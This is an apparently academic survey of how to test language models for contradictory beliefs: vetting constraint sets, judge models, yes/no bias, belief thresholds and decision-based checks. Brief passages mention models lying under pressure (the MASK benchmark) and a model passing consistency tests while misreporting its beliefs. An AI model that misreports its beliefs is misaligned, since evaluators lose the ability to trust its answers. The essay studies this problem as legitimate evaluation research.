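An evaluator can assume these rules more safely than most facts about dogs. Still, GPT-3 violated 42.8% of the applicable constraints, and an 11-billion-parameter version of Macaw violated 19.2%. One model answered that an egg's yolk surrounds the shell and that the shell surrounds the yolk.

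The pattern of violations suggests a cause other than ignorance of these words. GPT-3 answered "true" to only 12.6 per cent of the statements and did worst on symmetry and inverses, where one "true" requires another. Macaw answered "true" to 57.8 per cent and did worst on asymmetry, where one "true" requires a "false". A model that answered "true" at random at Macaw's rate would break asymmetry about 58 per cent of the time, but Macaw broke it 65 per cent of the time. Macaw seems to have responded to the parts and relation named in the question, but hardly at all to their order. If so, it failed to read the question properly, and its answers are little evidence of whether it accepts that when one part surrounds another, the second does not surround the first.

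Gu and colleagues' rule that "requires" is asymmetric is also doubtful. They define "A requires B" to mean that A cannot perform its primary function without B, and by that definition each blade of a pair of scissors requires the other. They also used their rules to expand 2,752 relations in the sketches into 11,720 labelled ones, so a mistake in a rule also puts mistakes in the answer key. Disagreement between crowdworkers caused fewer problems, since they contradicted each other in only 80 of the 11,720 cases, for example over whether a guitar's neck is part of the fingerboard or the fingerboard is part of the neck.

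### A second model as the judge

Writing rules by hand is slow, so some researchers use a second model to identify which of the first model's answers conflict. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents one such system, ConCoRD. It turns each answer into a statement, then uses a model trained on natural language inference to classify how each pair of statements is related. A solver then picks the set of answers that best balances the first model's confidence against these predicted relations.

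In one of their illustrations, the first model answers that Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia and also of Afghanistan. The judge labels these answers contradictory, so the solver changes the second to Kabul, which is correct. But the answers conflict only if a city cannot be the capital of two countries. The judge supplied that rule, so its verdict is not evidence that the first model had the rule.

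A judge model bases its verdict on its own training, including any background knowledge that the model under test lacks. The constraint is therefore just as external as one from a database, and it is harder to inspect because nobody has written it down. If the evaluator uses the model under test as the judge, the verdict is evidence about that model, but this amounts to asking it whether it accepts the constraint.

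Mitchell and colleagues start with an example in which the judge has to supply much less knowledge. Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet. Because Macaw stated the general rule, it is reasonable to call this an internal inconsistency, at least if Macaw took "a bird has feet" to cover sparrows. ConCoRD, however, treats constraints the model has stated the same way as constraints that only the judge knows.

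The method corrects answers well. On BeliefBank's questions, it raised the smaller Macaw model's F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914, while running the solver with BeliefBank's own constraints raised it only to 0.862. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than following rules fixed in advance, which is consistent with some of BeliefBank's rules being too strict. But they tuned the system on labelled facts, and the most accurate judge varied by dataset. Higher accuracy is also not evidence that Macaw itself held the constraints.

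A judge can confuse inconsistency with falsehood. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10. One pair consisted of the claims that the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated and that the earth is flat. These claims are compatible because the theory of evolution implies nothing about the shape of the earth. GPT-3.5 sometimes rated them 0, with the explanation that science supports the first and refutes the second. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

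Rajan and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as a judge of other models' answers about chains of places. Of the 201 inconsistencies it reported, 128 were false alarms. A current model would surely do better, but a judge that knows more will also apply more true constraints that a weaker model has never learned. Its reports therefore still wouldn't show whether the weaker model contradicted itself or only broke a rule it does not know.

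### How a false constraint creates a false charge

In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues added weak backward versions of their rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", listing all the entities with tails. They did this because, without backward rules, a solver could satisfy every forward rule by calling everything false. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. It also said that rats catch mice and have tails, and under several backward rules these answers counted as weak evidence that a rat is a cat. Together, those rules outweighed the rule that a rat is not a feline, and the solver changed the correct answer to "a rat is a cat". An evaluator who treated the backward rules as strict would have concluded that Macaw contradicted itself, even though every answer involved was true.

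The assumption that sibling categories exclude each other can cause the same problem. Kassner and colleagues call it an approximation, and it works for birds and fish. But if a hierarchy places "pet" and "predator" directly under "animal", the assumption implies that no pet is a predator. Anyone who says a cat is both then breaks two constraints. Siblings exclude each other only when the hierarchy divides things by a single principle, such as biological descent.

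Training a model on a soft rule can teach it something false. Calanzone and colleagues illustrate the training method for their LoCo-LMs ("logically consistent" language models) with the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly", which is true of an albatross but not of a penguin. Their training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability that the rule is satisfied, calculated as if the model's two answers were independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "a penguin is a bird" and 0.02 to "a penguin can fly". The rule fails when the first statement is true and the second false, so P = 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 0.03, and the penalty is about 3.5. If the model instead assigned 0.98 to "a penguin can fly", P would be about 0.98 and the penalty only 0.02, so training on this example would push the model towards the false answer.

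With BeliefBank's rules, the method raised consistency from 0.83 to 0.99 and F1 from 0.81 to 0.96 on animals and plants absent from the training data, so most of those rules must be good enough to help. It is less clear whether the model learned the rules themselves, because ordinary training on three quarters of the labelled training facts, without any rules, also raised consistency to 0.98.

False constraints matter more as models improve. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applicable constraints are false, and that two models break all 30 by answering correctly. The weaker model also breaks 200 true constraints, so 13 per cent of its 230 violations come from false constraints. The stronger model breaks only 10 true constraints, so 75 per cent of its 40 violations come from false ones. Its τ of 4 per cent would mostly measure the testers' mistakes. A constraint set that was good enough for Macaw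 could therefore be useless for a frontier model.

### Vetting the constraints

Most of these errors are avoidable, though the work is tedious. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. **Write each constraint as a full sentence.** State what X can be, which sense of an ambiguous word applies and the date on which the rule is true. "If X is in Ulster, X is in Ireland" needs a note saying whether Ireland is the island or the state.
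2. **Check each direction separately.** "If X is a dog, X has a tail" gives almost no support to its reverse. Mutual exclusion works both ways, but only if the two categories really have no members in common.
3. **Look for counterexamples among the test items.** Fill in X with every animal, place or person in the test and check the result against a source other than the one that supplied the rule. Two people should do this independently, and the evaluator should set aside any case on which they still disagree.
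4. **Mark the strength of the rule.** *Strict* rules are true of everything they cover. Rules *with exceptions* are true apart from a list of known cases. *Tendencies* are true of most things, but nobody can list the exceptions.
5. **Put the exceptions in the "if" part.** "If X is a bird and not a penguin, ostrich or other listed flightless species, X can fly" no longer applies to penguins, so a correct answer about them cannot count as a violation. Tendencies should stay out of τ altogether.
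6. **Review the violations after the test.** A person should check every violated constraint again, along with a random sample of the satisfied ones. Checking only the violations would lower τ every time a reviewer found a mistake, while a model that wrongly agreed with a false constraint would keep the credit.
7. **Publish the exact set, with its version.** Kassner and colleagues describe 2,612 constraints in BeliefBank, Mitchell and colleagues 4,060, and Calanzone and colleagues 2,224 implications. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting, but scores from these papers may not be comparable.

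A small spot check cannot replace the third step. Richardson and colleagues used a language model to filter their examples, which left about 500 to 1,000 for each kind of rule. Some of the authors then checked 50 at random and judged the quality to be high. But even if a reviewer finds no errors in 50 random examples, up to about 6 per cent of the set could still be wrong, at a 95 per cent confidence level. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the reviewer would need to check about 300 examples and find no errors.

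### Tests built on formal rules

Rules of order and probability need little of this work, because they are true by definition and have no exceptions. An evaluator can usually assume that a current model knows them. It is less safe to assume that the model recognised that a rule applied, or that the number taken from the model reflects a belief.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested 12 models on order in time, positions on a map and family relationships. In one test, they took a set of 20 items and asked about every pair, for example which of the two came first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no single order fits its answers. The score is roughly the share of pairs that would have to be reversed to make the answers consistent. On three sets of dates, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.1 and 9.5 per cent and GPT-4o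 between 1.1 and 13.7 per cent, while some smaller models scored above 60 per cent.

All of these models probably have the rule that "before" is transitive. But a model that does not know the dates has to guess, and separate guesses easily form a circle. The model's answers then contradict each other, but they hardly reflect settled beliefs. On the map questions, many models confused east and west because they put negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91, in the wrong order. That is an arithmetic mistake, and their idea of "east" may have been fine.

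When Lin and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, their "inconsistency" score became an error rate. Given the coordinates of every point on a fictional map, GPT-4o made no errors about which points lay further east or north. When it had to work out positions from a chain of distances between points, it got about 72 per cent of the comparisons wrong. Both tasks use the same rules about direction, so GPT-4o had the rules but failed to apply them over a long chain. The newer o4-mini mostly succeeded on the chain task, with error rates of 0 and 3.15 per cent on the two axes. In a family tree of 11 people, DeepSeek-R1 labelled one person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

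Bayes' theorem says how far new evidence should change a probability. If a model gives a patient a 40 per cent chance of diabetes and thinks the new measurements are three times as likely in diabetic patients, it should move to about 67 per cent. Imran and colleagues tested a version that compares two options, c₁ and c₂, after evidence x:

log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

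The left side is the change the model makes, and the right side is the change its own probabilities require. For example, if a speaker says they prefer reading social observers, the test measures how far this moves the model from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author. The researchers measured the correlation between the two sides across 6,460 such combinations. The correlation rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters.

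A correlation can be high even if a model always updates its probabilities too little. All the models did this, and that Qwen model's updates were only about half as large as they should have been. The testers don't need to supply any facts, because both sides of the equation come from the model. But the test treats the probability of a string of words as a degree of belief, and Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether those probabilities reflect beliefs that would guide action.

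Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*) tested seven instruction-tuned models on updating and on betting. They first gave each model part of a patient's record, asked for a diagnosis of diabetes and then revealed the rest. They compared the model's new probability with the one that Bayes' theorem gives from its other estimates. The average squared gap ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, equivalent to gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. The calculation needs the model's estimate of how likely a particular set of measurements is in a diabetic patient, which is hard to judge. If that estimate is poor, the gap grows even if the model updates sensibly.

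For the betting test, Pal and colleagues took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked each model for a probability and then offered it a bet at the market's odds. No model bet more than 79 per cent of the time on the side its stated probability favoured. They had first checked that most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. This check is easy to run and worth copying, because it makes it less likely that the models did not know how to turn a probability into a bet. However, they also told the models that the market was fair, which could be a reason to trust its price over one's own estimate. That would explain small bets or none, but it does not easily explain betting on the opposite side.

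*Beyond Calibration* by Li, He and Li (2026) has the probability test that assumes the least. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, and asked of each label whether it was correct, whether it was not correct and whether one of the other two was correct. Every question defined the labels and stated that exactly one applied, so the model did not need to know beforehand that the labels excluded each other. The evaluators needed no answer key either, because the probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1 whichever label is right.

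Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed this total by 0.064 on average. Random variation between repeats of the same question could explain only about 0.013 of that. Jev's probabilities for the three labels also added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. But its probabilities for two wordings of "not X" differed by 0.060, almost as much as the 0.064 error, so sensitivity to wording may explain part of the result.

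With Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the result depended on how the researchers obtained the probability, even though the rule and the items stayed the same. When they read it from the model's first output token, the average miss was 0.293, and the model in effect answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write the probability down, the average miss fell to 0.122, and the model was more likely to accept both statements than to reject both. Li, He and Li conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of reading the answer, so an evaluator has to check that method before calling any of these violations a conflict between beliefs.

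## Getting answers that can be treated as beliefs

A model can give contradictory answers without holding contradictory beliefs. Suppose it answers "yes" when asked whether an olm, a blind cave salamander, is an amphibian, and "yes" again when asked whether an olm is a fish. A large current model almost certainly accepts the true constraint "if X is an amphibian, X is not a fish", so it seems to have broken its own rule. But it may never have learned what an olm is, and so guessed both times. It may say "yes" to most questions of this form. Or it may have taken "fish" loosely to mean anything that lives in water and has gills, as olms do.

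### What a model without beliefs would score

A model that ignores the question might answer "yes" with probability y, independently each time. A "yes" followed by a "no" violates an implication such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", so the model violates a share 1 − y of the implications that apply. A second "yes" violates an exclusivity rule, such as the one about amphibians and fish, so the model violates a share y of the exclusivity rules that apply. With y = 0.8, those shares are 20 per cent and 80 per cent, even though the model's answers reflect no beliefs.

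The overall violation rate τ therefore depends on the mix of rules. About 70 per cent of BeliefBank's constraints are implications and 30 per cent are exclusivity rules. If a test applied them in that proportion, the expected rate would be 0.70 × (1 − y) + 0.30 × y:

| Chance of "yes" (y) | Implications violated | Exclusivity rules violated | τ with BeliefBank's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
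| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 30% |

A model that said "yes" to everything would score about 30 per cent, close to the 27.5 per cent Macaw scored. A good reason to use equal numbers of the two kinds of rule is that a guessing model would then score 50 per cent, whether it favoured "yes" or "no".

Macaw could distinguish true statements from false ones to some extent, though. Kassner and colleagues report that it said "yes" to about 98 per cent of the true statements (its recall), and that about 54 per cent of the statements it said "yes" to were true (its precision). A model that always said "yes" would have had a precision well below 50 per cent, because BeliefBank contains far fewer true statements than false ones. The many false statements Macaw accepted included "A poodle is a bathroom."

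A fairer baseline for Macaw would use separate error rates for true and false statements. Suppose that a fifth of the statements were true (an invented figure). Macaw's recall and precision would then imply that it said "yes" to about 21 per cent of the false ones. A model that made independent errors at Macaw's two rates would violate only 2 per cent of the implications between two true statements, but 21 per cent of the exclusivity rules that link a true statement to a false one. A tendency to say "yes" to odd questions could by itself explain this pattern. BeliefBank's consistency score pools both kinds of rule, so it can't show whether Macaw followed the pattern.

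Evaluators can estimate the baseline for their own test by shuffling the model's answers among the questions, recalculating τ, and repeating many times. Shuffling the answers to true statements and to false statements separately gives the stricter baseline. If the real τ is close to the shuffled values, the violations are weak evidence of a conflict between beliefs.

### How much current models lean

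Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate a judge's ability to tell two cases apart, called *sensitivity*, from a tendency to favour one answer, called the *criterion*. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies it to language models. In a pilot, four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. Whatever the prompt, each model identified at most 16 per cent of the AI messages. Judged by its answers alone, one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, would have seemed almost unable to tell the difference, but its confidence ratings put the messages in roughly the right order, scoring between 0.69 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

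Models can also lean towards "no". *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" on yes/no questions in every model tested, with larger and instruction-tuned models usually less biased. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that asking questions in a yes/no format changed models' answers significantly across tasks and languages. A lean towards "no" makes fewer constraints apply, and it causes violations of implications rather than of exclusivity rules.

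In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) use a simple check for whether a model favours "yes" or "no". They asked 29 models about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and one on questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a coin toss scores 50 per cent. Only nine models scored above 50 per cent, and the best scored 67.5 per cent. The smallest Qwen3 model got 54.8 per cent of all answers right but scored 9.5 per cent on this measure, because it nearly always said "yes". The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the same models may do better when they reason.

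The wording of a negation also strongly affected accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5 per cent of questions correctly when they began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5 per cent when they began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". It said "yes" to 84.5 per cent of the second group. Hasan and colleagues point out that people can use the second form to invite agreement, so a "yes" may mean "yes, it is correct". Many of these wrong answers are probably misreadings of the question, if they are errors at all.

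Replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels does not always help. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 1.35 million separate requests. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the options and sometimes labelled them A and B. On a scale from −1 to +1, where negative numbers mean a bias towards "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which the word "no" accounted for −0.70 and the position of the options for −0.21.

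GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly unbiased on the same yes/no questions (−0.08). But with neutral labels, it leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed (+0.42). A model with that habit could accept both "an olm is a fish" and "an olm is not a fish" even if it never had to say "yes". Such habits probably affect answers to moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answer, more than answers about well-known facts. Still, a researcher who used only one form of each question could mistake these habits for beliefs.

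### Choosing how to ask

The way an evaluator asks also changes how many constraints apply, so two tests with the same constraints can have very different denominators. BeliefBank's statements are mostly false, so an accurate model believes few of the constraints' "if" parts. Adding statements until true and false ones are balanced makes more constraints apply and lets the evaluator check accuracy on "yes" and "no" items separately.

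Each statement also needs a reversed question, such as "Is it false that an olm is a fish?" In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, models handled this form of negation better than the alternatives. If a statement counts as a belief only when the model says "yes" to the plain question and "no" to the reversed one, a model that guesses "yes" with probability y passes with probability y × (1 − y), which is 16 per cent at y = 0.8 and never more than 25 per cent. This requirement removes many constraints from the count, mostly those whose "if" part the model had accepted only because it tends to say "yes".

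Asking each question in three or more wordings helps to show whether an answer depends on one ambiguous word. Requiring the answers to agree also reduces the number of constraints that apply. The wordings must mean the same thing, so "Is an olm a kind of fish?" is a safe paraphrase, but "Would you find an olm at a fishmonger's?" is not.

Repeated samples show whether the model gives the same answer each time. The *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, must be above zero, or the repeats will be nearly identical. A majority vote does not remove a bias towards one answer and can make it worse. If a guessing model says "yes" 80 per cent of the time, at least six of ten samples will be "yes" for about 97 per cent of statements. Almost every constraint then applies, and the model appears to violate almost every exclusivity rule.

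An "I don't know" option removes some guesses. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure, which requires knowing what they believe. It asks about each fact three times in neutral terms and adds two indirect questions when the answer is binary. If a model does not know or gives inconsistent answers, it records "no belief". This category reduces the number of applicable constraints, sometimes severely for a cautious model. Evaluators should publish how many remain, because a low τ is less impressive if the model answered only the easiest questions.

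Each question should also have its own conversation, because a model can copy or build on its earlier answers. When Kassner and colleagues showed Macaw its own relevant answers, its consistency rose from 72.5 to 81.0 per cent, even without the constraint solver. Showing it these answers could also spread mistakes. When shown "A poodle is not a mammal", Macaw stopped accepting that a poodle is a dog. A shared conversation can increase or reduce the number of applicable constraints, and makes it hard to tell what the model would have answered without seeing its earlier answers.

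Finally, the evaluator has to set a threshold for belief before seeing the results. One option is to write three wordings of the plain question and three of the reversed one, and sample five answers to each wording. The model passes if at least 12 of the 15 answers in each set support the statement. A model that guessed afresh every time would pass for fewer than one statement in 1,000, even if it favored "yes" or "no". A model that always makes the same guess about olms could still pass, so passing does not prove that it knows anything about them.

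Dies and colleagues instead took their threshold from the model, using the lowest probability of "true" among the statements their classifier had labeled true. Because the classifier has three categories, this threshold can be as low as one third, so a statement can count as a "belief" even when its probability of being true is below one half.

A stricter threshold makes fewer constraints apply, but it can also raise τ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 constraints apply when the evaluator uses single answers, and the model violates 80 of them, so τ is 20 per cent. Under the stricter threshold, only 250 apply. The model believes the "then" part of 185, believes the opposite in 20 cases and has no clear belief in the other 45. This raises τ to 26 per cent, because τ includes all 65 cases in which the model does not believe the "then" part. Only the 20 cases in which it believes the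 opposite, or 8 per cent of the applicable constraints, could be contradictions.

### Stable answers that collapse

Even perfect agreement between samples can be misleading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then added misleading context. For example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer after several simulated peers named Jacob Palis. Accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

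Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer is more robust if the model also knows the facts around it. They collected 2,000 facts with an average of about eight *neighbours* each, such as things one would need to know first or things that follow from the fact. They sampled each main question 30 times and each neighbour ten times. Their score is:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. If a model always answers the main question and seven of its eight neighbours correctly, but gets the eighth right only half the time, the score is about 0.92. If it always gets the eighth wrong, the score is zero, which seems harsh for one gap in its knowledge.

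The score predicted which answers the model would keep. In one comparison, the researchers took only questions that the model had answered correctly every time and added one piece of misleading peer discussion. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 per cent on the third or so of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 per cent on those with the lowest. For the version trained to reason, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 per cent. A model that changes its answer when several peers disagree may be acting reasonably, since a person might do the same. The change shows that the belief is easy to dislodge, but not that the model never had it.

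Dies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They measured how often a belief stayed above their threshold when combined with other statements that the model did not reject. The probability of the belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in this stability. In 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them.

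### Checking answers against decisions

A belief should also affect what the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used four medical tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions, and tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

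Their first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used in its decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If more patients in the first group turn out to be ill, the diagnosis used information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the other models.

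The second test checks whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama 4 Scout failed on children with fever. Neither test requires the evaluator to know how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues take a pass to mean that the model behaves as if it holds the stated belief, but they caution that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting what it believes.

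### One belief behind many answers

The hidden number, z, that Smolin and Wilder treat as the belief draws on many responses instead of one. For nine models, with 500 cases in each of three subjects, they fitted it to three judgements of probability and 13 decisions per case. The chance of choosing an action depends on z through a simple curve:

logit(chance of the action) = a + b × logit(z)

The *logit* of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The number a sets how high the belief must be before the model tends to act, and b, which must be positive, sets how sharply its choices change around that point. Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions, which suggests that the responses reflected one underlying quantity.

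For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. An evaluator testing thousands of constraints on such a model could therefore ask for one probability per statement and save the longer set of questions for violations that matter. This shortcut would be risky with a weak model.

They also sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for several probabilities after each. In the two models they tested this way, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Each sample should therefore include new reasoning, because repeating only the final question would make the model look more settled than it is.

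### Three notions of belief

The three studies' criteria would give different results for some models. Suppose a model is certain that olms are fish, answers every related question accordingly and acts on it. Xu and colleagues would score it zero because they count only correct answers. Under the other two studies' criteria, this could count as a belief, since neither requires beliefs to be true. Including false beliefs helps an evaluator who is looking for contradictions, because at least one belief in any contradiction must be false.

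They also differ in how they treat uncertainty. If a model gives a patient a 60 per cent chance of kidney disease and acts accordingly, Yamin and colleagues, like Smolin and Wilder, treat that as a degree of belief. A yes/no test has to count it as either a belief or no belief, depending on the threshold. The methods in those two studies also need many uncertain cases of the same kind, so they suit medical risk better than a single fact about olms.

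The more serious difference is how much consistency each notion requires. Yamin and colleagues separately tested whether the models' probabilities obeyed a basic law of probability, and found that models which did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Their notion allows more conflict between beliefs than the neighbour score does. Ren and colleagues record "no belief" when the answers are inconsistent, which is sensible in a test of lying but would hide the contradictions that a consistency test is meant to find. If "an olm is an amphibian" counted as a belief only when the model also denied that an olm is a fish, the test could never find a model that believed both. The checks for belief should therefore reword and repeat one statement at a time, or use related facts that the constraints under test do not link to it.

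## Asking the model whether it accepts the constraint

If a model believes both that an olm is an amphibian and that an olm is a fish, the next step is to find out whether it accepts that no amphibian is a fish. The simplest way is to ask it, though what the answer shows depends on the form of the question.

### Three forms of question test

An evaluator can ask about the general rule, ask about one instance of it, or try to get the model to state the rule without mentioning it first. The table shows a question of each kind for the rule that no bird is a fish. It pairs each question with one about a false rule of the same form, that no bird is a predator.

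| Form | Question about the true rule | Question about the false rule | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Can any animal be both a bird and a fish? | Can any animal be both a bird and a predator? | "No", then "yes" |
| Instance | If a swallow is a bird, can it be a fish? | If a swallow is a bird, can it be a predator? | "No", then "yes" |
| Unprompted statement | What can an animal not be if it is a bird? | What can an animal not be if it is a predator? | The first list includes fish, and the second leaves out birds |

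A model that gives the same answer to everything passes none of the yes/no pairs, and one that guesses passes at most a quarter. The false rule should still be tempting. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of the gap between producing facts and verifying them, points out that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". Reversing a true rule is often a good way to write a tempting false one. "Every bird is a sparrow" has the same nouns as "every sparrow is a bird", so a model that responds only to the nouns will accept both.

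The general question is closest to the constraint, but everyday wording can make it weaker than the constraint. "Do dogs have tails?", one of the questions suggested in the BeliefBank paper, asks about a *generic*, a statement about a kind that allows exceptions. People accept "Ducks lay eggs", although only females do. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested 12 models and found that they judge such statements much as people do, by weighing how common a property is against how well it distinguishes the kind. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians but does little to distinguish them from other people.

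A "yes" to "Do dogs have tails?" does not commit a model to "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and a "no" to a generic does not mean the model thinks the property is rare. It is better to ask whether every dog, without exception, has a tail. Even this wording can fail because, as Abassy and colleagues note, people sometimes accept "All ducks lay eggs", and earlier studies found that models overgeneralise in a similar way.

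A question about a specific instance is easier to understand than one about the general rule, but a model can often answer it without using the rule. It may answer that a swallow is not a fish using only facts about swallows. A question with an invented word, such as "If a dax is a bird, can it be a fish?", avoids this because the model has only the two categories to base its answer on.

An unprompted statement of the rule is the best evidence of the three, because the evaluator has not suggested the answer. The absence of one shows much less, because a model can obey a rule that it fails to list, just as few people would think to mention that birds are not fish. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) considers a related case, where a model judges several answers likely but prefers some of them when it has to produce one.

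All three forms belong in a separate conversation from the questions about olms, so that neither set of answers affects the other.

### Asking about the opposite rule

Another way to make a false partner is to negate the rule's conclusion, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) did in *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* with samples from a set of 1,104 rules. One rule was that people cannot eat a food if it contains something they are allergic to, and its false partner was that they can eat it. A model got credit only if it accepted the rule and rejected the partner. GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 did worse than crowdworkers, especially on rules with several facts in the "if" part.

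Their score was pass or fail, but the pair has four possible outcomes:

- **Accepts the rule and rejects its opposite.** The model endorses the constraint.
- **Rejects the rule and accepts its opposite.** The model disagrees with the constraint.
- **Rejects both.** The model may not know, or may think that neither is true without exception. For "if X is a bird, X can fly", this is the right response.
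- **Accepts both.** The model probably leans towards agreement or has misread one of the questions.

Wang and colleagues phrased each rule in five ways and averaged the results, but the phrasings did not all mean the same thing. One was about whether the rule was "very likely to be true", while others were about whether the premise entailed the conclusion. For any rule with rare exceptions, a model could correctly answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the others, and the average would make it look unsure.

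### How REFLEX asks about each step

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built question tests into a system called REFLEX. They illustrate it with the question "Which animal gives live birth?", where the options are a giraffe and a spider. When asked about each option separately, the model said "yes" to both and was more confident about the spider. REFLEX then works as follows:

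1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth".
2. The model generates reasons for each statement. For giraffes, it gave "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". For spiders, it gave "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent".
3. REFLEX asks the model whether each reason is true and records the answer with a confidence score.
4. It asks whether the reasons together imply the statement. This is the question test, and the model's confidence becomes the weight of the rule.
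5. It repeats the process for the reasons themselves and for the negation of each statement, up to five levels deep. It also adds rules that a statement and its negation should not both be true or both be false, and that exactly one option should be chosen.
6. A constraint solver finds the least costly way to remove the conflicts, either by flipping beliefs or by breaking rules. Here, it changed "spiders give live birth" to false.

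The model was Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model specially trained to generate and check reasons. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, its raw answers satisfied 87.0, 88.2 and 85.7 per cent of the applicable rules, which rose to 96.1, 95.9 and 96.6 per cent after the solver's repairs. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point, so the repairs made the model's beliefs more consistent without noticeably improving its answers.

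Much of the repair depended on the negation rules, and there is little need to ask a model whether it accepts those. In a trial on development data, consistency rose from 87.5 to 96.1 per cent when the solver had all the rules. It rose to only 90.4 per cent without the negation rules, but to 93.8 per cent without the rules that the model had generated.

### What REFLEX's violation rate counts

REFLEX has the model rate every generated rule, but τ counts a rule that the model rates as probably invalid as much as one it rates as almost certainly valid. The algorithm adds each rule to the graph whatever its score, and the formula for τ has no minimum score.

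The solver weights these rules by the model's confidence in them. With the published settings, and leaving aside a further adjustment at the edges of the graph, flipping a belief with a raw confidence of 0.9 carries a penalty of e^(9 × (0.9 − 1)), or about 0.41. Breaking a rule with the same raw confidence carries a penalty of 1.02 × e^(36 × (0.9 − 1)), or about 0.03. The solver can therefore break a rule with little penalty unless the model is almost certain of it, but τ still counts a full violation. REFLEX deletes the rules that conflict with the repaired beliefs, but the published score after repair must include them, or it would be 100 per cent. Some of the remaining violations may be correct rejections of bad rules.

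It would be easy to calculate τ from the same data for only the constraints the model endorses. In an invented example, 100 generated rules apply and the model violates 13. When asked, it rejects eight of those 13 and seven of the 87 it satisfies. The ordinary τ is 13 per cent, but the model violates only five of the 85 rules it endorses, or 5.9 per cent. Kassner and colleagues had the scores for this calculation but published only the overall rate.

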